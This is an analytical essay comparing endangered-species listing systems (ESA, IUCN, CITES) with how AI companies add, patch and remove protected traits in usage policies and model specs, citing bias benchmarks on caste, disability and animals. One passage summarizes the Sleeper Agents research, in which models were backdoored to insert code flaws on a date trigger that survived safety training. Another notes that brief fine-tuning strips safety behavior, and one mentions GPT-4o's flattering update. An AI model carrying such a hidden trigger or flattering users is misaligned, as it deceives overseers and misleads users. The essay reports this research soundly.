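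The calculation also treats listing as the only way out. Of the 404 species in the Center's Southeast petition, 51 had joined the list after 15 years, while the agency had turned down 71 and the Center had withdrawn 139 after new research. Listings were therefore only about a fifth of the exits. If that were true of the whole queue, 34 listings a year would mean about 174 exits, and 400 species would wait an average of 2.3 years. But this petition may not be typical, and 159 of its species were still waiting. (Those four figures add up to 420, so some species probably count twice.)

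Two other differences make the match less impressive. Puckett and colleagues reported a median, while Little's law gives a mean, which a few very long waits can raise. The law also assumes a steady queue. At three listings in nearly two years, clearing 400 species would take more than 250 years. This shows that the queue will keep growing at this pace unless the agency turns most species down, but it is not a forecast.

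### Where AI companies lose time

An AI company can add a trait to its list without a year of fieldwork, but other steps cause delays. Someone has to notice that the trait is missing. The company then has to write it into the policy or model spec, train its models on the change, and replace the old models that people still use.

Noticing is the hardest stage to measure, because no company publishes the date when it first heard about a gap. For disability, most of the delay seems to have come after Anthropic noticed the gap. By June 2024 it had covered disability in both Claude's training and the exploitation clause, but it took another 29 months to add disability to the discrimination clause.

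Writing goes in batches. The four versions of Anthropic's policy took effect 265, 466 and 423 days apart, an average of nearly 13 months. Suppose a gap comes to light on a random day in that period and Anthropic fixes it in the next version. On average, it waits half of whichever interval it falls in, and it is more likely to fall in a long one:

(265² + 466² + 423²) / (2 × 1,154) ≈ 202 days

Over the total of 1,154 days, the average wait for listing would be between six and seven months, even if Anthropic never rejected or forgot anything. CITES has the same kind of delay between conferences. Unlike the ESA's delay, this kind wouldn't get shorter if more staff were hired. Anthropic could nearly eliminate its own delay by adding single traits between major revisions, though users would then have to keep up with more frequent rule changes.

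The order can differ for a model spec, because training may already be under way when the new text appears. OpenAI aims for its spec to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present, which suggests it expects to close most gaps between the text and the model's behavior within about three months. But that aim applies to the document as a whole, and the company gives no figure for how far training actually lags behind the text.

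OpenAI could fairly easily report when each new rule appeared in its spec and which model first followed it reliably. It already tests models of different ages against the spec and publishes the results by section. It notes that older models do slightly worse, partly because some of the rules are newer than the models. With the added dates, outsiders could measure how long the training stage takes, much as Puckett and colleagues measured waits under the ESA.

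Replacing old models can take longer than training new ones. A letting agency that has built a screening tool on one version of a model may be reluctant to switch, because a new version could change the tool's results. Ordinary users get attached to old models too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people complained. Until a company retires a model, anyone using it may get the old behavior, even if the spec has since changed. The company can partly close this gap by running a new filter on the old model's output.

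If the writing stage takes seven months, training takes three, and a business keeps its old model for another year, a person with a newly recognized trait waits 22 months for protection. This is only an illustration that combines Anthropic's revision dates, OpenAI's aim, and a guess about the business. But it suggests that AI protections can take about as long as the ESA's legal timetable, even though changing the text takes minutes.

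### Emergency listings and quick patches

The ESA lets the agency list a species at once, without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, if an emergency poses a significant risk to the species' well-being. The agency must explain the emergency in detail and withdraw the emergency rule if the evidence turns out not to support it. The rule expires after 240 days unless the agency has completed an ordinary listing by then. For species with a "precluded" finding, the Act requires the agency to watch for such emergencies and respond promptly.

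The agency rarely does this. One exception was the Dixie Valley toad, which lives only in a few spring-fed wetlands in Nevada. The Center petitioned for it in 2017, and a company later began building a geothermal plant next to the springs. The agency issued an emergency rule in April 2022 and finished the permanent listing on December 2, just before the emergency rule ran out.

The permanent listing took eight months, after the petition had gone more than four years without producing any protection. A toad with a tiny range is easier to assess than a turtle found in 14 states, but the case suggests that much of a typical 12-year wait is spent in the queue rather than on the science. The expiry date probably also helped, because the toad would have lost its protection if the agency had missed it.

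AI companies can patch a model even faster. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's model spec already included a rule against flattering people, so the company could fix the problem without writing a new one.

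Restoring an old version of the model wouldn't help someone whose trait had never been on the list, because the old version would lack the protection too. Adding a line to the system prompt might help. If people suddenly started using a chatbot to identify and exclude members of a particular clan, the company could tell the model that day to treat clan like ethnicity. That would cover the company's own app, but businesses that build on the model usually write their own prompts, so the letting agency's screening tool might not get the new line.

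A patch of this kind also lacks the safeguards of an emergency listing. The company might not publish it, doesn't have to give reasons, and can remove it without telling anyone. The patch may stay in place for years after the emergency is over. If it expired after 240 days, the company would have to either add clan to the written list or explain why the protection was ending.

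## Reviewing and removing entries

An emergency listing under the ESA lapses after 240 days, but an ordinary entry stays in force until the agency issues another rule to remove it. Old entries therefore need regular checks, and somebody has to decide when to remove one.

### Routine reviews

The agencies must review every listed species at least once every five years. Staff check whether the species' status has changed and whether it should be reclassified or delisted (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Five-Year Status Reviews*, 2026). Most reviews recommend no change, including 42 of the 50 recent reviews examined in *A new metric for conducting 5-year reviews to evaluate recovery progress* (Davis, Molano-Flores and colleagues, 2024). That share was at least 92% in every report to Congress since 2011, according to Li's *Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing the Endangered Species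 Act* (2026). Li is a former Fish and Wildlife Service official who now works for the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife.

A result of "no change" can mean that a species has stopped declining, that it is still declining, or that nobody knows. The reviews have no standard format, and some contain very little. For *Tracking species recovery status to improve U.S. endangered species act decisions* (Davis, Molano-Flores and colleagues, 2024), nine people scored the review of the Winkler cactus, listed since 1998. Of their scores for past and future changes, 58% were "unknown".

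Many reviews are also late, and people on both sides have sued over them. The Pacific Legal Foundation sued in 2005 over about 100 California species, and the agency completed 58 of the missing reviews in 2008. Plaintiffs in a Washington state case said some species had been listed for decades without a review, Courthouse News Service reported. Conservationists sued for stronger protection of the northern spotted owl, whose occupied territories had fallen from 14,000 in 1993 to 3,000 or fewer, according to the Missoula Current. California's own endangered species law imposes a similar duty, and Pacific Legal Foundation's *Why state needs to follow endangered species review mandate* counts 231 overdue reviews there.

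A finished review doesn't change the list by itself, because removing a species requires a full rulemaking, just as listing one does. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) gives review dates for about 30 species, and nine of those dates were more than five years old in July. In 2017, reviewers recommended removing the Nashville crayfish, and the agency plans to make its final decision in fiscal 2027. In 2008, staff reviewed the tidewater goby, a small California fish, and recommended downlisting it from endangered to threatened, but it is still listed as endangered 18 years later.

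Removals may soon speed up. If Congress grants its budget request, the Department of the Interior (2026) expects to propose or finalize 15 delisting or downlisting rules in fiscal 2027, compared with five listing packages. According to the department, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum argues that delisting is the right measure of success and says nearly 97% of species ever listed are still on the list. The true share is probably nearer 95%, since the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Delisted Species* had 133 entries in late 2025 and well over 2,000 species remained listed. A high share doesn't show that the entries are out of date, since Davis and colleagues found no current path to recovery for about 38% of the species they examined.

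The IUCN marks a Red List assessment as needing an update once it is ten years old. The old grade stays in place, but readers can see that it may be wrong. To keep about 176,000 assessments less than ten years old, scientists would have to redo some 17,600 a year, besides assessing new species. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* (Lin, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) found that about 1% of assessed species changed grade each year from 2007 to 2024. Only 5% to 33% of a year's changes reflected a real improvement or decline. The rest were corrections due to better information, revised taxonomy or earlier mistakes.

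CITES periodically reviews listed species but has no deadline for covering them all. Its scientific committees choose which species to review and rely on governments to volunteer for the work. Moving or deleting a species takes the same two-thirds vote as adding one, according to the Congressional Research Service, so just over a third of the voters can keep an outdated entry in place.

### Three ways off the ESA list

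A species can leave the ESA list because it has recovered, has gone extinct or should never have been listed.

| Route | What the best available data must show | Removals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The species has recovered and no longer counts as endangered or threatened | More than 70 | Northeastern bulrush, a wetland plant (removal announced in June 2026) |
| Extinction | The species is extinct | At least 32 | Bachman's warbler (listed 1967, removed 2023) |
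| Error | New information shows that it doesn't count as endangered or threatened, or isn't a valid species | About 30 | Pine barrens treefrog in Florida (listed 1977, removed 1983) |

The first two totals come from Davis and colleagues, and the third is roughly the remainder of the 133 official removals. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) counts 40 recoveries since the start of Trump's first term in 2017. That is about half of all recoveries under the Act, though the count includes Biden's four years.

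Western Caucus Foundation's *The Endangered Species Act at 50* (2023), a report critical of the Act, argues that 36 of 62 official recoveries were listing errors, because the species had never been in as much danger as the agency thought. If so, the Act has saved fewer species than its supporters say. But the agency found that those species didn't need protection and removed them, even if it gave the wrong reason.

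Extinction is hard to prove too. In 2021 the agency proposed removing 23 species as extinct, and two years later it removed 21 of them. It kept a Hawaiian plant because surveys had found habitat where some might survive, according to Defenders of Wildlife's *Majority Hadn’t Been Seen Prior to Their Listing*. It still hasn't decided about the ivory-billed woodpecker, which some birdwatchers say they have seen.

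To decide whether a species has recovered, the agencies must consider the same five factors and apply the same standards as when they list one. In November 2025, they proposed an edit to this rule. The marked-up text from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) deletes the word "recovered" and the requirement that an error come to light through new information. To remove a species, an agency would then only have to show that it doesn't meet the definition now. The Wildlife Society notes that this would restore the 2019 wording.

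The edit has some logic, since a species that isn't in danger doesn't belong on the list, whatever the reason. But the current wording stops a new administration from removing a species just because it interprets the old evidence differently from its predecessor. That protection would matter most for species with little data, where two officials can reasonably disagree about the same studies.

### Two political decisions about wolves

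Biologists released Canadian wolves in Yellowstone and central Idaho in 1995 and 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Gray Wolf Under the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2020), listing a species generally obliges the agency to write a recovery plan. The goal for the northern Rockies was at least 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves for three consecutive years. The wolves reached that goal by 2002 and numbered about 1,650 by the end of 2010.

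The Fish and Wildlife Service tried to delist gray wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains in 2008 and again in 2009. In the 2009 rule, it left Wyoming's wolves on the list because it thought the state's management plan was too weak. A federal judge struck down that rule in August 2010, ruling that the Endangered Species Act didn't let the agency protect only part of a listed population.

In April 2011 Congress used a short provision in a budget bill to order the Interior Department to reissue the 2009 rule within 60 days and to bar courts from reviewing the reissued rule. Congress itself had never before removed a species from the list. Ranchers and hunters said the wolves had met the biologists' goals years earlier, but lawsuits had kept the states from managing them. Conservation groups answered that 300 wolves were too few for long-term genetic health and that other unpopular animals would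 be removed next.

The agency's own biologists considered the wolves recovered, so Congress was overruling a judge's reading of the statute more than the science. The population didn't collapse, and about 1,700 wolves remained at the end of 2015. But in 2021, Idaho and Montana passed laws to let people kill many more. The agency decided in 2024 that the wolves didn't need to go back on the list, and a judge told it in 2025 to reconsider.

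In Europe, politicians reduced protection for wolves against scientific advice. The Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, used to give wolves its strictest level of protection. In 2022, Switzerland proposed lowering that level, but the EU opposed the change as scientifically unjustified and the treaty's members rejected it. On December 3, 2024, the members approved the same change at the EU's request. It took effect in March 2025, and in June the EU amended its habitats law to match. Governments may now allow wolf hunting more easily, though they must still keep the species in good condition.

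The European Commission pointed out that the EU had about 20,300 wolves in 2023, up from about 11,200 in 2012, and that they killed at least 65,500 farm animals a year. Opponents replied that wolves killed only about 0.07% of the EU's sheep a year, and that fences and guard dogs would help farmers more than hunting. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a specialist group of the IUCN, called the proposal premature and faulty. The IUCN classed the wolf as "least concern" across Europe, but some separate populations, such as the Scandinavian one, were much smaller and more at risk.

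The number of wolves changed little between the two votes, so new biological evidence can't explain much of the EU's reversal. The EU had mainly changed its mind about how much livestock loss farmers should have to bear. Elected governments may reasonably decide that, but it would have been clearer to say that the wolf's status was much the same and the livestock losses were no longer acceptable.

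### Whether removal should need stronger evidence

Unlike the ESA, the IUCN and CITES make removal slower than addition. A species can move to a higher-risk Red List grade at once, but can move to a lower-risk one only after it has failed to meet the higher grade's criteria for five years. CITES parties normally have to move a species from Appendix I to Appendix II and monitor trade for at least two intervals between conferences before they can delete it. They also keep a species that may be extinct in Appendix I if trade could threaten it on rediscovery. Under the ESA, the agency must monitor a recovered species for at least five years after removing it, and can list it again in an emergency.

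The usual argument for caution is that extinction is permanent. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, came off state, national and international lists in 1996 after a successful recovery program. Lin and colleagues report that its numbers fell by about 75% between 2001 and 2006, and that it went back on the Red List as endangered. The case supports continued monitoring more than a five-year wait, because the crash began about five years after removal.

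The threshold formula can show how much delay matters. Suppose a mistaken removal takes 12 years to reverse and a mistaken decision to keep an entry lasts five years, until the next review. Let h be the yearly harm of lacking needed protection, c the yearly cost of a needless entry, and p the probability that protection is needed. Removal has an expected cost of 12ph, and keeping the entry has one of 5(1 − p)c. Keeping it is better when

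12ph > 5(1 − p)c, and therefore p > 5c / (5c + 12h)

If h and c are equal, the threshold is 5/17, or about 29%. The agency should then remove a species only if it is at least 71% sure that protection is unnecessary. But if a needless entry lasts ten years, as the crayfish entry may, the threshold rises to 10/22, or about 45%. Slow removal therefore weakens the case for protecting species when the need is uncertain.

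The formula gives the same threshold for a species that isn't yet on the list, so irreversible loss is a reason to protect species on modest evidence but not, by itself, a reason to treat removal differently from addition. A better reason to treat them differently is that most evidence about a listed species comes from years when the law protected it. A wolf population that grew while hunting was illegal may shrink once hunting is legal. Whoever proposes removing an entry should therefore have to show what will happen without it, which is harder than showing that things are going well with it.

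But stale entries use up money and attention. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Downlisting and Delisting Workplan* gives this as a reason for removals, along with keeping the lists accurate and recognizing success. After humpback whales improved to "least concern" on the Red List in 2008, some conservationists wanted their local status changed too, so that money could go to species in more danger.

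However, Lin and colleagues found little research on whether funding shifts when a species' grade changes. The EU's main conservation fund gave a disproportionate share to species of least concern between 1992 and 2013, so popular animals may keep their funding whatever their grade. According to Davis and colleagues, about 80% of US government spending on listed species goes to 5% of them, so removing an obscure sedge would free very little money. Keeping a recovered species on the list probably does more harm to the list's credibility than to conservation budgets. Landowners have good reason to doubt the rest of the list if they have to work around a crayfish that the government's own biologists think has recovered.

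### Removals from AI policies

An outdated entry in an AI policy usually does less harm than one on the Endangered Species Act (ESA) list. If people stopped discriminating by caste, keeping the word "caste" in Anthropic's clause would do almost no harm. But an entry for postcodes would block a delivery firm's harmless requests every day. Companies could therefore review broad traits rarely and proxies, such as postcodes, often. Removing an entry by mistake can do lasting harm even though the entry is easy to restore, because a tenant who lost a flat in the meantime doesn't get it back.

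Deletions are easier to find at some companies than at others. Anthropic puts a banner on each old usage policy saying it has been replaced, but the archived page from June 2024 doesn't summarize the changes, so readers have to compare the texts to notice that the catch-all phrase was removed. OpenAI's model spec is open source, so anyone can use software to compare versions. Meta's website marks additions and deletions in its content rules, so reporters could see exactly what it had narrowed in January 2025. None of these methods shows why a phrase was removed.

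OpenAI did explain one removal, when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Eight months earlier, the company had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, the only category in which that model scored above low. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework's new criteria and that it would handle the risk through the model spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

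OpenAI made this removal by changing the test for being on the list, which none of the ESA's three routes describes. It didn't claim that its models had become less persuasive, or that it had discovered a factual error in the old assessment. Companies need to be able to change their tests, since their early criteria were partly guesswork. But a new test can remove an entry even when the danger hasn't changed, so a company that adopts one should publish how each existing entry scores under both the old and new tests.

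### Why deleting the text may not change the model

When the Fish and Wildlife Service removes a species from its list, the ban on harming it under that entry ends on a set date. A model's behavior has no such end date, because deleting a sentence from the model spec doesn't change the numbers inside the model, adjusted during training, that determine its replies. Even a newly trained model may behave the old way, because it can learn the behavior from other examples or from ordinary text.

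OpenAI's spec provides an example from outside protected lists. It advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers, so deleting the advice would probably make little difference.

A behavior can also survive training meant to remove it. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so an ordinary rule about protected traits may be easier to undo.

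Other behavior disappears by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training on just ten harmful examples could remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behavior, and that even harmless training data could weaken it. A company that deletes an entry therefore can't be sure whether the model will keep the old behavior.

If a company deleted an entry for postcodes, the delivery firm might keep getting refusals for months. If it deleted caste, Claude might still refuse to help a landlord exclude Dalits, but tenants couldn't rely on that after the next round of training. The company might not notice either problem, because evaluations like OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test what the current spec contains, and a test for a deleted rule could easily disappear with it. The company could keep the old test for at least the next two models to see whether the deletion had changed their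 behaviour.

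## What lists leave out, and the side effects of listing

Scientists have assessed every known bird species for the IUCN Red List, but only about one in a hundred known insect species. Governments and campaigners use these assessments to choose what to protect, so a beetle nobody has studied is less likely to be protected. The table gives the approximate share of named species in each group that the IUCN had assessed by the end of 2025.

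| Group | Share of named species assessed |
|---|---|
| Birds | 100% |
| Mammals | About 90% |
| Amphibians | About 90% |
| Reptiles | About 85% |
| Fish | Just over 75% |
| Plants | Under 20% |
| Insects | About 1% |
| Fungi | Under 1% |

The IUCN's criteria don't apply to many fungi because they count as micro-organisms (Our World in Data, 2026), but most of the gap in the Red List's coverage of fungi comes from a lack of research. IUCN NL's *First 1,000 fungi on IUCN Red List reveal growing threats* puts the number of named fungi at around 155,000 and the true number at about 2.5 million. A thousand assessments therefore cover about 0.6% of named species and 0.04% of the estimated total.

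These gaps make it hard to say how threatened a group of species is. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives a figure only for the few groups in which assessors have evaluated more than 80% of species. A figure for insects would be close to meaningless, because assessors may have started with the species that worried them most.

People also prefer some species to others. The economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996) that US spending on listed vertebrates depended more on features such as an animal's size than on how endangered it was. Plants and invertebrates take longer to be listed than vertebrates.

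However, plants can be listed in large numbers and still be poorly protected. They make up more than half of the US species on the ESA list, but the ban on take covers only animals, so landowners can generally dig up a listed plant on their own land. CITES covers over five times as many plant species as animal species, mainly because its parties listed the whole orchid family.

### Landowners who felled their pines early

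Listing can also harm the species it is meant to protect. The red-cockaded woodpecker, on the US list since 1970, usually digs its nest holes in living pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner with a woodpecker colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest, and the lost timber could be worth $30,000 to $200,000. A landowner without woodpeckers could avoid ever having this duty by cutting the pines before they were old enough to attract the birds.

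Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners did this. They used data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They estimated how the number of colonies affected the chance that the owner had cut the trees, controlling for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

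A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think this average probably reflects large changes by a few owners. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

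At 5 miles, where the risk of new woodpeckers should be greatest, the effect wasn't statistically significant, possibly because some of the nearest owners already had woodpeckers and couldn't legally cut. The comparison also partly reflects geography, because 171 colonies is the average for the Sandhills counties, where most of the birds in the study area live. Landowners there may have differed in other ways from those elsewhere.

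Other researchers have found similar behavior. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that landowners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to clear-cut them. An earlier study, Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found this response only among industrial landowners. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), by John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood, found that developers near Tucson, Arizona, built about a year sooner on land that the government had proposed as critical habitat for a pygmy owl.

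But the effect may not last. Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in North Carolina in the 1980s, but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which owners protect the woodpeckers they already have and face no new restrictions if more arrive. The agreements may explain the decline, although the agency had also drafted guidelines in 1992 that would have halved the required acreage. Early cutting didn't end, however. In 2006 landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cut down mature pines after the agency told them it had found woodpeckers nearby, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

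The ESA had the opposite effect on public land. Lueck and Michael found that it reduced logging in the National Forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government decides what to cut. So their results show that a rule gives private owners a reason to act early if it applies only once an animal arrives, costs them a lot and offers them nothing in return. They don't show that listing harms species in general. The government's narrower reading of "harm" since July 2026 probably weakens that reason to act early. Researchers could test this by checking whether owners near woodpeckers now let their pines grow older.

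### Trade before a ban

Traders have a similar reason to act early when they know a ban is coming. Governments must file CITES proposals at least 150 days before a conference, and changes normally take effect 90 days after it. Anyone who reads the proposals therefore has at least 240 days to export animals legally before a ban begins.

In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (2007), Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues found that when CITES parties moved species to Appendix I, legal trade in them rose before the bans took effect. They warned that last-minute bans can increase trade, and they preferred managing it earlier. Their article is a two-page commentary in *Nature*, and it's better evidence that trade surges before bans than that bans fail.

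Suppose dealers export 1,000 parrots a year and double that in the last year before a ban. Over the five years starting with that one, they would export 5,000 birds without the ban but only 2,000 with it, if the ban works. Smugglers would have to move 3,000 birds to cancel the gain. But if only a few thousand parrots were left in the wild, the extra 1,000 exported before the ban could do lasting damage.

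Later work doesn't settle whether bans do more good than harm. Challender, Harrop and MacMillan (2014) found little comprehensive review of whether CITES works. A major difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the treaty, a problem Challender et al. (2025) describe for environmental treaties in general. The Wire Science reports that many conservation groups consider CITES one of their best tools, while Sabri Zain of the wildlife trade group TRAFFIC thinks it relies too heavily on bans. An exporting country can suspend exports itself as soon as someone proposes a ban, without waiting for this debate to end.

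### Caste, age and disability

AI researchers also study some categories much more than others. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of all research on bias in language AI concerns gender. It tests 11 models on six traits, including caste, which earlier tests of indirect bias had left out.

Their questions describe two people and ask, for instance, which of them is the criminal. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give the answer, so the right response is "unknown". The text either names the people's groups or only hints at them, for example by saying that one person prays namaz, the Muslim daily prayer. Vedula and colleagues kept only hints that volunteers reliably linked to a group. No hint for race passed, so they had to drop race, which leaves a gap in their own test's coverage.

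They calculate a model's bias score as

S = (1 − a)(2s − 1)

where a is the share of "unknown" answers and s is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always guessed, and chose the stereotype 80% of the time, would score 0.6. A model that always answered "unknown", or whose guesses went equally both ways, would score 0.

On ambiguous questions, the eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.05 when the text named the groups and 0.31 when it only hinted at them. The table shows their average scores with hints alone, and then with hints plus an instruction to be fair and five worked examples. It also shows whether Anthropic's discrimination clause named each trait before November 2026.

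| Trait | In Anthropic's clause? | Hints only | With fairness instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | No | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Social and economic status | No | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Age | No | 0.30 | Under 0.06 |
| Region | Roughly, as national origin | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Religion | Yes | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gender | Yes | Above 0.30 for three models | 0.01 |

The eight models in the table seem to treat the traits on Anthropic's list better than other traits. Anthropic made none of these models, so its list can't be the reason. More likely, the traits that companies list are also the ones that laws, researchers and ordinary writing have dealt with most. The pattern also isn't entirely reliable. Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the trait with the least bias, but three models scored 0.38, 0.32 and 0.31 on it. Even if the other five had scored zero, the average would be 0.13, which is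 higher than for religion.

Meta's case suggests that listing a trait in one document may have little effect on a model. Meta's rules for Facebook name caste as a protected characteristic, yet its Llama-3.3-70B had the highest caste score of all, at 0.71. It still scored 0.56 with the fairness instruction and examples. Those rules cover what people post, and there is no indication that Meta used them to train Llama.

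The three closed models did better overall, but two of them still had trouble with caste. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.10 across all traits but scored 0.23 on caste, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 0.03 but scored 0.15. Both are small models, and Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Haiku before adding caste to its clause. The strongest current models may do better.

Other tests support the finding on caste. *Sima AIunty* (2026) asked models to judge possible marriage partners from the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family of a stated caste. The models' judgments differed by caste even when they were told to ignore it. This instruction weakened Llama's preference for same-caste partners, but the model still favored castes closer to the one it was assigned. A model playing a traditional relative might be expected to show such preferences, but the instruction also told it not to adopt biased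 views.

*IndiCASA* (2025) tested small models for Indian stereotypes, including stereotypes about disability, a category Anthropic's clause also left out until November 2026. Disability bias was consistently high. Higher scores mean more stereotyping, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 35.1 on disability and 32.5 on caste. Most models scored lower on religion, including Google's Gemma-3 1B at 12.3.

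None of these tests can separate the effect of a list from the effect of training data. *Sima AIunty* suggests comparing versions of the same model from before and after alignment, the training that teaches it how to behave. This comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of one entry, because alignment changes many things at once. A company could run a better test by training two copies of a model on specs that differ only in whether they name caste.

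Outsiders could make a rougher comparison. They could measure Claude's bias on caste, which Anthropic has added to its clause, and on age, which it hasn't. If C is the caste score and A the age score, the estimated effect of the listing is

(C after − C before) − (A after − A before)

Suppose the score for caste falls from 0.23 to 0.10 while the score for age falls from 0.15 to 0.10. If general progress would have lowered both scores equally, the caste score has fallen by 0.08 more than that progress explains. That assumption could easily be wrong, since Anthropic might use new training data about caste for some other reason.

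### Animals on and off the farm

Models are also inconsistent about animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They called the use of animals for fur wrong 49% of the time, compared with 28% for meat.

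In a separate test, four models continued phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. They approved or didn't object 59.4% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This pattern is closer to the preferences of many Western people than to any published list. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both training text and alignment contribute, but they can't identify the cause.

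Models may also act differently from how they talk. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book trips for enthusiastic customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In each of 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved harm to animals, such as a bullfight for someone seeking an authentic Seville spectacle. Choosing at random would have avoided harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 19%.

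The 65% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a good travel agent doesn't choose at random and some of the gap reflects attention to what the customer wanted. But performance varied widely between scenarios, from avoiding a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time to avoiding a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, the models generally did better where the harm had received more publicity (rank correlation 0.58, p = 0.039). This looks a lot like coverage bias, although 13 scenarios is a small sample and the correlation doesn't show what the models learned from.

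The researchers then told the models they worked for a company that favored trips good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming animals may have caused much of the improvement, but the new instructions also changed the company's general values. Testing a version that mentioned only people and places would show how much the word "animals" mattered.

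In another experiment, models killed far fewer animals when the scoring rules mentioned morality, even though the rules didn't mention animals. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simple farm game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used a little fuel. When the instructions said that the crew's score included its morality, five of the six models with a reasoning mode killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six killed more than 84%.

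This supports the case for general principles, since the models treated the pig as a possible moral concern without being told to. But adding four points about how the tractor worked weakened the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 then killed 18% of the animals it met instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% instead of 4%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A rule that named animals might have kept more of its effect, though this comparison doesn't test that.

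All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. If either result were equally likely for each model, all nine would match only about once in 256 times. This seems to contradict Jotautaitė and colleagues, but they compared farmed animals with cats, dogs and dolphins, not opossums and boars. A tractor driver may also spare a pig because it belongs to the farmer. So a single score for "attitudes to animals" could hide opposite preferences.

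Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* offers the clearest evidence on the effect of training data. It scores models on 13 aspects of their reasoning about animals. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.555, the lowest of the models tested, but after training on about 3,000 artificial documents about compassion, it scored 0.723, slightly above GPT-4.1. So training text can change a score substantially even when no list changes.

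However, the group that supplied the documents also helped develop the benchmark, so the model may partly have learned what the grader rewards. Some of the grading is also debatable. One model would save a wild boar before a farmed pig because of the boar's role in its ecosystem. The grader marked the model down, though many conservationists would consider that a good reason. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* describes the benchmark, which its developers have since renamed ANIMA, as one of only two public benchmarks of language models' bias against animals.

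### Searching a spec for gaps

Researchers can look for gaps in a model spec by comparing models' behavior or by checking the text itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took the first approach. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting but has no moral. They then compared answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

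Disagreement was a useful warning: where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five broke or possibly broke OpenAI's spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they largely agreed. When every model fails in a different way, the spec may be impossible to follow. But the judges were also AI models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time on whether an answer followed the spec, sometimes because they interpreted the same words differently.

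Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models may disagree because of their training even if the spec is fine, and that a flaw every model handles the same way produces no disagreement. They therefore checked the text directly, splitting OpenAI's spec of August 18, 2026 into 405 rules and having Claude Opus 5 look for pairs of equally ranked rules that no single answer could satisfy. It proposed 13 contradictions, and human reviewers confirmed five.

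One of the five would affect the novelist with the bigoted character. Under OpenAI's spec, the model should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong when it answers questions about them, but it shouldn't impose its views on creative work. Xie and colleagues think these rules conflict if a user asks for a fictional speech in favor of slavery. Arguably they don't, because a request for a speech isn't a question about slavery, but a model might not read the rules that way. Adding one sentence to the spec would remove the ambiguity.

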